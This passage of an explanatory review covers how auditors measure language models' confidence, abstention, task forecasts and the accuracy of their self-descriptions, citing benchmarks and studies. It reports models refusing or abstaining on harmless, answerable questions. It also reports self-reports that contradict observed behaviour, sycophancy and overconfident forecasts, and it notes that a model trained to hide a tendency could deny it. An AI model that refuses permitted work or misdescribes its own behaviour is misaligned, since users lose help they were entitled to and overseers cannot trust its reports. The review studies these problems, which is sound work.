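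The score can still be poor. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) tested a similar score, the probability of "yes" when a model is asked whether it is confident in the answer it just gave. The AUROC was 0.92 for a small Llama 3 model on reading comprehension, but 0.42, worse than chance, for GPT-3.5 on programming contests.

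### The same answer after different prompts

Whether token confidence beats stated confidence can depend on which text comes before the answer when the auditor reads its probability.

Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for a total of 20 combinations. Each model answered every question once, using Tian and colleagues' prompt for a guess and a probability. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and computed the answer's token confidence after different prompts, including the bare question followed by "Answer:" and the prompt that had produced the answer.

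| Average over 20 combinations | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

An auditor who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than token confidence does, but would conclude the opposite from the same answers after using the original prompt. Token confidence discriminated better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations.

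The two ECE figures for token confidence are almost equal only because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Within each combination, changing the prompt moved the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap's average size after the bare question (0.304). The prompt changed which signal was better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only changes too large to be sampling error. It also changed which signal had the better AUROC in eight.

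The level of token confidence explains why the results went in opposite directions. Token confidence averaged 15% after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 73% after the original prompt, which was too high in every combination. Confidence after the original prompt was usually closer to the model's accuracy when the model got more than half its answers right, but it was never closer when the model got fewer than half right.

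A likely reason for the low figure is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer is improbable however sure the model is. Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed little, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess eliminated stated confidence's lead in AUROC, which went from 0.153 to −0.019. With multiple-choice questions, where the bare prompt already asks for a single letter, changing the prompt never changed which signal had the higher AUROC.

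The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. An auditor should therefore measure token confidence using the same prompt that produced the answer, and publish that prompt in full. A cut-off chosen under one prompt, such as "send anything below 60% to a human", will not be reliable under another.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang wrote answers into a model's reply and let the model add only the probability that the answer was right. On TriviaQA, a correct answer got 11 points more confidence under the dataset's preferred name than under another accepted name. Across the datasets, the reference answer got less than 6 points more than a wrong answer taken from another model, and in 46% of these pairs both answers got the same confidence. It is therefore a weak check on an answer to ask one of these models how likely it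 is to be right.

There is less evidence about frontier models because so few return token probabilities. Hsiao could compare stated confidence with a token-based method only within the GPT family. That method, G-Eval, averages the possible ratings of a text, weighted by their probabilities. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, stated confidence agreed steadily more with human ratings of summaries, while G-Eval's agreement rose and fell. In the GPT-5 models, stated confidence also held up better on the more subjective criteria. This comparison, too, is about judging text rather than answering factual questions.

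### Estimating a probability by counting

Without log-probabilities, an auditor can use sample agreement as an estimate. If an answer's true probability is $p$, the standard error after $k$ samples is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

For $p = 0.9$ and 100 samples, the standard error is 0.03, so the estimate will usually fall within 6 points of the truth. Getting within 1 point takes about 3,500 samples. An interface that reports log-probabilities gives the figure in one reply, or in a few, because the reported values vary slightly. Chauvin and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuate over two weeks. The hardware and the other requests a server is handling can slightly change the arithmetic.

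Rare tokens are much harder to measure by repeated sampling. A token with probability $p$ has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of appearing at least once in $k$ samples. If $p$ is 0.001, an auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the token, and one appearance would hardly distinguish 0.001 from 0.003. This matters when an auditor is looking for something a model says only occasionally. Log-probabilities do not always help, because a rare token may not be among the five or 20 that the interface returns.

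The auditor also has to sample at temperature 1. Other temperatures divide the logits by $T$ before the software computes the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, "Canberra" in the Australian example would appear in 94% of samples instead of 78%, and at temperature zero it would appear in all of them. An auditor who overlooked the temperature setting would mistake its effect for the model's own certainty.

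Sampling error can also make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of exactly 70% on every question, and 70% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 0. If an auditor estimates each probability from five samples, then by chance all five will match the answer on some questions and only two will on others. Accuracy will still be 70% at every estimated probability, so the measured ECE will be about 0.17, entirely because of sampling error. With 100 samples per question, it will still be about 0.04.

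Some questions about a model need far fewer samples because errors on individual items average out. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether one model derives from another by looking for a faint correlation across many thousands of texts. When they simulated an interface without token probabilities, the test still worked with a rough estimate from a single query. Sampling therefore requires the most queries when the auditor wants to know how sure the model was of one particular answer.

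### Asking fifty follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues' method, QueRE, gets more information about each answer by following it with about 50 yes-or-no questions to the model, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. Sam and colleagues record the probability of "yes" for each question and add a few direct confidence scores. They then train a linear classifier, on questions with known answers, to predict from these numbers whether the model was right.

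They compared QueRE with classifiers trained on the full set of logits and on activations. These are AUROC figures for Llama 3 70B:

| Question set | QueRE | Logits | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open factual questions) | 0.953 | 0.666 | 0.712 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.901 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up answers) | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.597 |
| DHate (spotting hate speech) | 0.790 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

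The first row shows that one simple readout of the activations, taken at the last token of the prompt, missed information that the 50 follow-up questions brought out. It does not show that activations contain less information than replies, because the model computes its follow-up answers from its activations. Anyone with white-box access could also ask the same questions. On hate speech, the same kind of readout was perfect and the questions did much worse.

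QueRE's advantage was also smaller on closed models. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.678, slightly below the 0.696 for agreement among ten samples. It did better on programming contests, with 0.792 against 0.500 for sample agreement. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 are old models, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

It is doubtful how much of this is self-knowledge. If "yes" to "Are you able to explain your answer?" goes with wrong answers in the training data, the classifier learns to treat "yes" as evidence that an answer is wrong. Sam and colleagues also replaced the questions with unrelated pieces of text and could still predict correctness to some extent, though usually less well. QueRE can therefore be good at detecting a model's errors even when the model's statements about itself are false.

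Although Sam and colleagues call the method black-box, in its standard form it reads the probability of "yes", which is grey-box access. For interfaces that return only text, they propose asking each follow-up question $k$ times and using the share of "yes" replies. They prove that, with $n$ training questions, the classifier's weights approach the best possible ones at the rate

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}\right)$$

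The term $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the usual error from having a limited number of training questions. The term $\sqrt{n}/k$ comes from sampling, and it grows with $n$ unless the auditor also takes more samples. With 1,000 training questions and 100 samples each, the sampling term is ten times the first, ignoring constants that the result does not specify. That design already requires 5 million short replies (1,000 questions × 50 follow-ups × 100 samples).

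In practice, far fewer samples may be enough, since the formula gives an upper limit on the error. When Sam and colleagues simulated sampling for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, AUROC fell by less than 2 points. But QueRE scored only 0.589 with the real probabilities, about 9 points above chance, so a loss of nearly 2 points would be about a fifth of that margin. The samples also came from the reported probabilities, not from new calls to the model.

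### One yes-or-no reading per question

Some interfaces hide token probabilities but offer logit bias, which lets the user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses logit bias to measure calibration.

Suppose the model must reply "A" if a statement is true and "B" if it is false. At temperature zero it writes whichever letter has the higher logit. To test whether it gives "A" a probability of at least $t$, the auditor adds

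$$b = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the logit of "A". For $t = 0.9$ this means subtracting about 2.2. If the model still writes "A", its original probability was at least 90%. Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows the range by half each time, so seven queries locate the probability to within 1 point. Ordinary sampling can need thousands for the same precision.

Plaud and colleagues found that one query per question is enough to estimate calibration over a whole set. They split the questions at random into groups and test each group at a different threshold. Suppose 1,000 statements are tested at 80%, and 400 pass, of which 300 are true. Another 1,000 are tested at 90%, and 250 pass, of which 200 are true. The model's confidence must then be between 80% and 90% for about 150 statements per 1,000, and about 100 of those are true. Accuracy in that range is 67%, compared with a confidence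 of about 85%, so the model is overconfident there. The auditor learns this without knowing the exact probability for any single statement.

An auditor can estimate the Brier score using only one randomly chosen threshold $t$ per question. A true statement that fails the test scores $2(1-t)$, a false statement that passes scores $2t$, and everything else scores 0. The average of these scores is an unbiased estimate.

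An auditor using threshold tests needs more questions than one who can see the probabilities. By Plaud and colleagues' bounds, the squared error of the calibration estimate shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/5}$ for $N$ questions with threshold tests, compared with $N^{-2/3}$ with full probabilities. At those rates, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions with threshold tests and about 32 times as many with full probabilities.

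On four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the one-query estimate came much closer to the calibration error of the hidden probabilities than an estimate from stated confidence did. This comparison is a little unfair because stated confidence is a separate signal with its own calibration error. Sampling and the halving search are fairer comparisons; to do as well as the one-query estimate, sampling needed several calls per question and the halving search needed four or five.

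The method depends on logit bias, which not every interface offers, and on questions with two possible answers. It is also not quite text-only, because the auditor reads only text but adjusts the logits before the model samples a token.

### Models that reason before they answer

For a model that writes out its reasoning first, counting answers and reading token probabilities no longer measure the same thing. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for one possible chain of reasoning and $a$ for an answer. The overall probability of the answer is

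$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Repeated sampling estimates the left-hand side, because each sample follows a new chain of reasoning. A log-probability returned with a single reply corresponds to $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given the one chain of reasoning in that reply.

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, and the model then copies its conclusion into the answer with 99% probability. The token probability will be about 99% whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney, so it mostly measures how reliably the model repeats its conclusion. Repeatedly sampling both the reasoning and the answer gives about 70% Canberra and 30% Sydney, which is much closer to what an auditor wants to know.

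Log-probabilities would save this auditor very little work. With these numbers, averaging the final token probabilities over many chains instead of counting answers reduces the samples needed for the same precision by only about 5%, because almost all the uncertainty is in which chain the model writes. A confidence the model states at the end also depends on the one chain before it, so the auditor should collect it from several runs too.

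Each run is expensive because the model generates its reasoning for every sample, even if the provider hides it. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, GPT-5 used 2,919 output tokens to answer a question about how to start writing a first API, and 1,792 of them were hidden reasoning. A hundred samples of that question would use nearly 300,000 tokens.

Kim and Kang switched off reasoning in the only one of their five main models that had a thinking mode, and neither Sam and colleagues nor Plaud and colleagues tested a reasoning model. Their results therefore show only how well token probabilities and their substitutes work when a model answers straight away. An auditor who wants to know how stable a reasoning model's answer is should sample complete runs, even if the interface offers log-probabilities.

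## Does a model know what it cannot do?

A confidence score shows how sure a model is of an answer it has already given. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know, or predict before starting a task that it will fail. An auditor can check abstentions and predictions from text by marking answers and running the tasks.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Most tests reward guessing over leaving a blank, because a guess is sometimes right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers. Its 6,000 short factual questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences and mathematics. The model has no tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

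A second model marks each reply as right ($c$), partly right ($p$), wrong ($i$) or withheld ($a$). The score is

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and the other two outcomes add zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

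Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. Here is how it scores under four policies:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | −20 | 100% |
| Withhold half at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 | 38% |
| Withhold the half it is least sure of | 35 | 15 | 50 | 20 | 23% |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

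A low error rate can come from caution alone. Withholding answers at random requires no self-knowledge, yet it cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 38%. It also improves the score, because a model that is usually wrong gains by answering less often.

An auditor can check whether a model withheld answers to the questions it would have got wrong by asking those questions again and insisting on an answer. The random withholder would get 20 of its 50 withheld questions right, the same 40% as on the questions it answered. The selective one would get only 5 of its 50 withheld questions right, against 35 of the 50 it answered. If "answered" and "withheld" count as two levels of confidence, the AUROC is 0.50 for the random withholder and 0.81 for the selective one. Jackson and colleagues asked a model each question only once, so their scores can't show this difference.

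In 2025 the test was so hard that a model withholding every answer would have come fourth out of 36, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and had the highest score, at just 4.8.

The score also depends on how much risk the model takes. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, giving it earns $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ points on average, so to maximize its score the model should answer whenever $q$ is above 50%. The instructions do not mention this threshold. Even with perfect estimates, a model that withheld answers it thought 60% likely to be right would score lower on average than if it gave them.

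Scores have since risen a great deal. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions, removing those that were public or too easy and fixing faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 private questions, according to the company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

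Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. The leaderboard doesn't include how many of its unanswered questions Carbon would have got right, so we can't tell whether Carbon is also better at recognizing what it can't answer.

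An earlier version of the leaderboard, from September 2026, has a clearer case of caution. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small has learned few specialist facts, so it probably achieved this rate by answering very few questions. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately, with two thirds of the weight on accuracy. A model that answered no questions would still get full marks for hallucination rate, which makes up the other third.

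### Questions that have no answer

An auditor who asks about things that do not exist does not need an answer key. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and papers. A few may exist anyway, but a reply that explains one is generally fabricated. An auditor can also generate new ones that were not in any model's training data.

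The wording of a question greatly affects whether a model treats an invented concept as real. Across the six open models that Jung and Gonen tested most fully, 16.2% of replies accepted an invented concept when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% explained it when asked what it meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 3% of a sample of invented terms but explained 35% of them. An auditor who only asks "Does this exist?" will therefore overestimate how often the model abstains in ordinary use, where people usually assume that what they ask about is real.

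Caution also makes these results harder to interpret, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common real ones too. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false claims about related things.

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. It mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as who painted a mural in an invented town. The model had to label each reply as an answer, an admission that it did not know, or a refusal on policy grounds.

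| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 0.1% |

Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but it also abstained on more than a third of the answerable ones. Llama abstained on only 11% of the unanswerable questions, but that figure depended heavily on the prompt. With a shorter version of the same instructions, it abstained on 73% of them, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%. Since a change of wording can shift the result this much, an auditor can hardly treat either figure as a measure of how well the model knows its limits.

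The separate label keeps policy refusals from counting as admissions of ignorance, as copyright refusals did in *ConfidenceBench*. Qwen2.5-1.5B labelled 67% of its replies as policy refusals, though the questions were harmless. It may have mixed up the labels. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same partial credit for refusing, dodging the question and failing to recognize its subject. Jackson and colleagues' marking instructions also group refusals with admissions of ignorance. A model that refused to discuss medicine would avoid the penalty for wrong answers on health questions, however much medicine it knew.

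Even a good balance between the two columns may not show self-knowledge. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and letter patterns of 120 questions. It separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98, although it had none of the answers. Its clues included words such as "observatory" and "festival". A language model could also have recognized invented questions by their style. A fairer test would pair each invented question with a real one about something obscure, in the same wording.

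### Predicting success before, during and after a task

Abstention gives the auditor one bit per question, while a forecast of success gives a probability. A forecast can be more useful for tasks that take many steps, since the user may want to know the odds before paying for the attempt.

Barkan and colleagues, who found every model overconfident on short programming tasks, also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts, one at a time, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They picked the contracts so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one, which meant that accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

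Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. By becoming more selective, Sonnet made better use of its existing ability to tell contracts it could do from those it couldn't, but that ability did not improve. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even after repeatedly seeing themselves fail.

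To study longer work, Barkan and colleagues gave models 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new forecast after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. The models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

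*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder repair tasks and had a separate copy of the model make the forecasts. Before the attempt, this copy could read the code but not run or change it. After the attempt, it reviewed the proposed fix, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
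|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast after a neutral review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a neutral review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For all three models, the forecast made before the attempt discriminated slightly better than the neutral review, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case the forecast rose from 45% to 82% once the copy had seen the fix, which failed. But with so few tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Most of these figures are hard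 to tell apart from 0.5, while the overconfidence is much better established.

Looking for bugs lowered every model's forecasts of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 for fixes that failed, so the search did not help it distinguish between them. Hsiao's warning about overconfidence may have had the same effect. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for fixes that failed, which suggests that they found real faults, though the difference could be chance.

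Forecasts made during the attempt were no more helpful. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The fall was about as large on tasks it went on to solve as on tasks it failed.

The command-line study *Blind Spots*, from October 2026, asked for forecasts from the task description alone. In this table of results from its easier benchmark, each forecast is the success rate plus the reported gap:

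| | Success on one attempt | Average forecast | Gap in points | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 85% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 84% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 92% |

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line work. Its predicted success exceeds its actual success by 16 points less than Qwen3.5-9B's does, but 13 of those points come from succeeding more often and only 3 from predicting less success. GLM-5.2, a far larger model, has the smallest gap even though its forecasts are the highest. The differences in overconfidence here therefore mostly reflect differences in ability. On a harder benchmark, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success fell, and the gaps grew to 41, 24 and 15 points.

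None of these three studies covers the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those models would probably look less overconfident on the same tasks simply because they would succeed more often.

### What counts as being able to do a task

An auditor has to know what a model can do before calling its forecast wrong, and one failed attempt isn't enough to show that. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail a single attempt 80% of the time, and the chance that it fails every attempt drops below 5% only at 14 attempts. Even 32 failures in 32 attempts rule out only success rates above about 9%, using the same 5% threshold. These figures also assume that the model was trying to solve the task each time.

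The last column of the table shows how much the number of attempts matters. Qwen3.5-9B solves 42% of the tasks on a single attempt but 85% at least once in 32. Whether it can do a task that it solves one time in ten depends on what "can" means. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by asking the model for its probability of success on one attempt, then comparing that forecast with its success rate over many attempts.

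Results also depend on the software that connects the model to the computer. In *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B solved 43% of the tasks with one such program and 25% with another. GLM-5.2 solved between 73% and 84%. The forecasting prompt mentioned only "a terminal environment", so the model could not take the software into account. An 80% forecast from Qwen would be 37 points too high with the first program and 55 with the second. Some of what looks like poor self-knowledge may come from the prompt's failure to specify the software.

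The same goes for factual questions. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. This helps the user, but it means the auditor is testing the search as well as the model. An auditor should therefore tell the model which tools it will have, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets, and then run the task under those conditions.

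### Knowing the task or knowing oneself

A model can also forecast well by noticing which tasks are hard for everyone. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A model that can tell easy tasks from hard ones but knows nothing about itself might predict 90% for the first group and 10% for the second. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.90, well above anything in Kaddour and colleagues' results. The ability to recognize hard tasks could also explain the better-than-chance discrimination that Barkan and colleagues found.

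Self-ratings other than confidence have this problem as well. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate their effort, ability and confidence, among other things, from 1 to 10. Effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. Each model's best rating improved AUROC by an average of between 7 and 10 points, though choosing the best rating after seeing the results inflates this gain somewhat. Effort was the most useful rating on tasks that needed reasoning. But a model that reports great effort on a puzzle may only have recognized that the puzzle is hard, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not claim that the ratings reflect real self-monitoring.

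One control is to group tasks by how often other models solve them and measure discrimination within each group. In the example above, AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, because the model gives every task in a group the same forecast. The groups must be narrow enough that the tasks in each are about equally hard.

A stronger control uses two models of similar overall ability, A and B. Each forecasts its own results and the other's, from the same task descriptions and with the same tools. If A knows something about itself, it should predict its own results better than B does, and the reverse should hold for B. Testing both models matters because one may just be the better forecaster. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared two models in a similar way and found only a small advantage when a model predicted its own results.

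Tasks that one model can do and another cannot are the most informative, since general difficulty gives no reason to expect different results. *Blind Spots* describes two such tasks. On one, which involved an authenticated network connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none, so Qwen's forecast showed no knowledge of its weakness. On the other, Qwen predicted 18% and solved it once in 32 attempts, while GLM predicted 96% and solved it 29 times. A shared sense of difficulty could not have produced both forecasts. Two tasks picked as illustrations prove little, but an auditor could collect a few hundred like them using only prompts, replies and test results.

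## Do a model's descriptions of itself stay the same and match its behaviour?

An auditor can check a model's forecast about one task by running the task, but needs many observations to check a description of its general behaviour, such as "I rarely refuse reasonable requests". An auditor who has only text can still measure whether the model repeats the description when asked again, whether the description stays the same when the question is reworded or asked in a new conversation, and whether it matches what the model does. Only the match with behaviour is evidence that the description is true.

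### Steady answers

Models' descriptions of themselves are fairly stable on average, although individual answers vary. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tested 50 models on a set of personality questionnaires in which some items appeared twice. When a prompt was repeated word for word, the models gave exactly the same answer 70.5% of the time. Their scores on the two occasions, averaged over 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, correlated at 0.915.

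A model can also give consistent answers when it plays a role. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 answered questionnaires as each of 28 survey respondents, 20 times each. Its reliability was 0.93, compared with 0.78 in published studies of people who took such questionnaires twice. Because GPT-5.4 was answering as other people, its consistency cannot have come from self-knowledge.

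Training can also make a model's descriptions of itself more consistent. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, the models' scores on a standard personality questionnaire varied 40% less between runs. A model that has learned to describe itself as careful will do so every time, whether or not it is careful, and a model trained to hide a tendency may deny it just as consistently.

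A model's self-descriptions may stay the same when a question is repeated but change when it is asked in a different way. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that language models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. Of the 300 questions, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, and 60 were short scenarios with four options. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

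A model's answers can also depend on earlier questions in the same conversation. Contreras cites earlier work in which models' answers drifted towards socially desirable traits, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more questionnaire items. Asking each question in a separate conversation avoids this drift.

### The reliability ceiling

Repeatability does matter for one purpose, which is that it limits how well a report can predict behaviour. If either measurement is noisy, the correlation between them will be low even when the underlying match is perfect. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced:

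$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{report}}\;\rho_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

Each $\rho$ is a reliability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a measurement that repeats perfectly. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root, except through chance variation in the sample. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the ceiling is about 0.75. The formula can also be used to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* does this with the same two reliabilities, correcting an observed correlation of 0.50 to 0.67.

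Measures of a model's behaviour are usually less reliable than its self-reports. If the self-report has a reliability of 0.97 and the measure of behaviour only 0.31, the highest correlation an auditor can expect between them is 0.55. Asking the model another thousand times will hardly raise that limit, so collecting more observations of its behaviour would help more.

### Broad traits and behaviour

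Han and colleagues tested whether personality scores predict behaviour in 12 assistant models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in the Big Five inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a second questionnaire on self-control. They also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, such as a card game in which they chose how many cards to turn over and lost points if they turned over a bad one. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked each model for its view on a moral dilemma, then asked again with a user's opposing opinion placed before the question.

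Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links running in the predicted direction.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores on the questionnaires rose sharply, but their sycophantic behaviour changed little and inconsistently.

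However, this is weak evidence that any particular self-report was false. A model that agrees it is "someone who is cautious" has made no claim about how it will play a card game. Han and colleagues also used people as the basis for predicting which way each trait would be linked to behaviour, and the links could be different in a model. Some of the same researchers later noted that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20.

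Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the statements more closely to the behaviour they tested. They turned questionnaire items into statements about giving advice, such as recommending that an angry person imagine the other side's position. From 155 of these statements they generated scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, after which 2,262 scenarios remained, and ten people gave their own preference between the two actions. The researchers then sampled 20 replies per scenario from each of 25 models, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended.

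In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

The researchers compared models' self-reports with their advice, using only scenarios on which people were divided so that a model could not simply follow an obvious social norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Across the four traits tested, models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their behaviour. When a single model agreed more strongly with a statement, its advice sometimes followed that statement less.

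The rankings are better evidence than the headline result on impulsiveness. A rating in the middle of the scale doesn't correspond to giving impulsive advice 50% of the time, because that rate depends on how rash the impulsive option is in each scenario. The prompt also limited replies to two sentences and forbade recommending both actions. Without that rule, most models often hedged, so a model that calls itself cautious may be accurately describing the hedging its users normally see.

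Another possible reason for poor predictions is that psychologists designed the questionnaires for people. To remove this problem, Contreras grouped the models' answers statistically into five traits. He then compared each model's self-reported scores with ratings of its replies to 20 ordinary requests. 151 people rated the replies, and a panel of three language models rated them separately.

| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation after correcting for reliability |
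|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. Noise cannot explain this, since the ceilings ran from 0.55 to 0.78. The clearest failure was on guardedness, where people agreed with each other most but the models' self-descriptions did not match their ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

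For verbosity, the uncorrected correlation was 0.40, or 71% of its ceiling of about 0.56, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing that interval by the ceiling gives a range from −0.3 to well above 1, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a perfect one. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12) and predicted unrequested offers of further help somewhat better (0.35). Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

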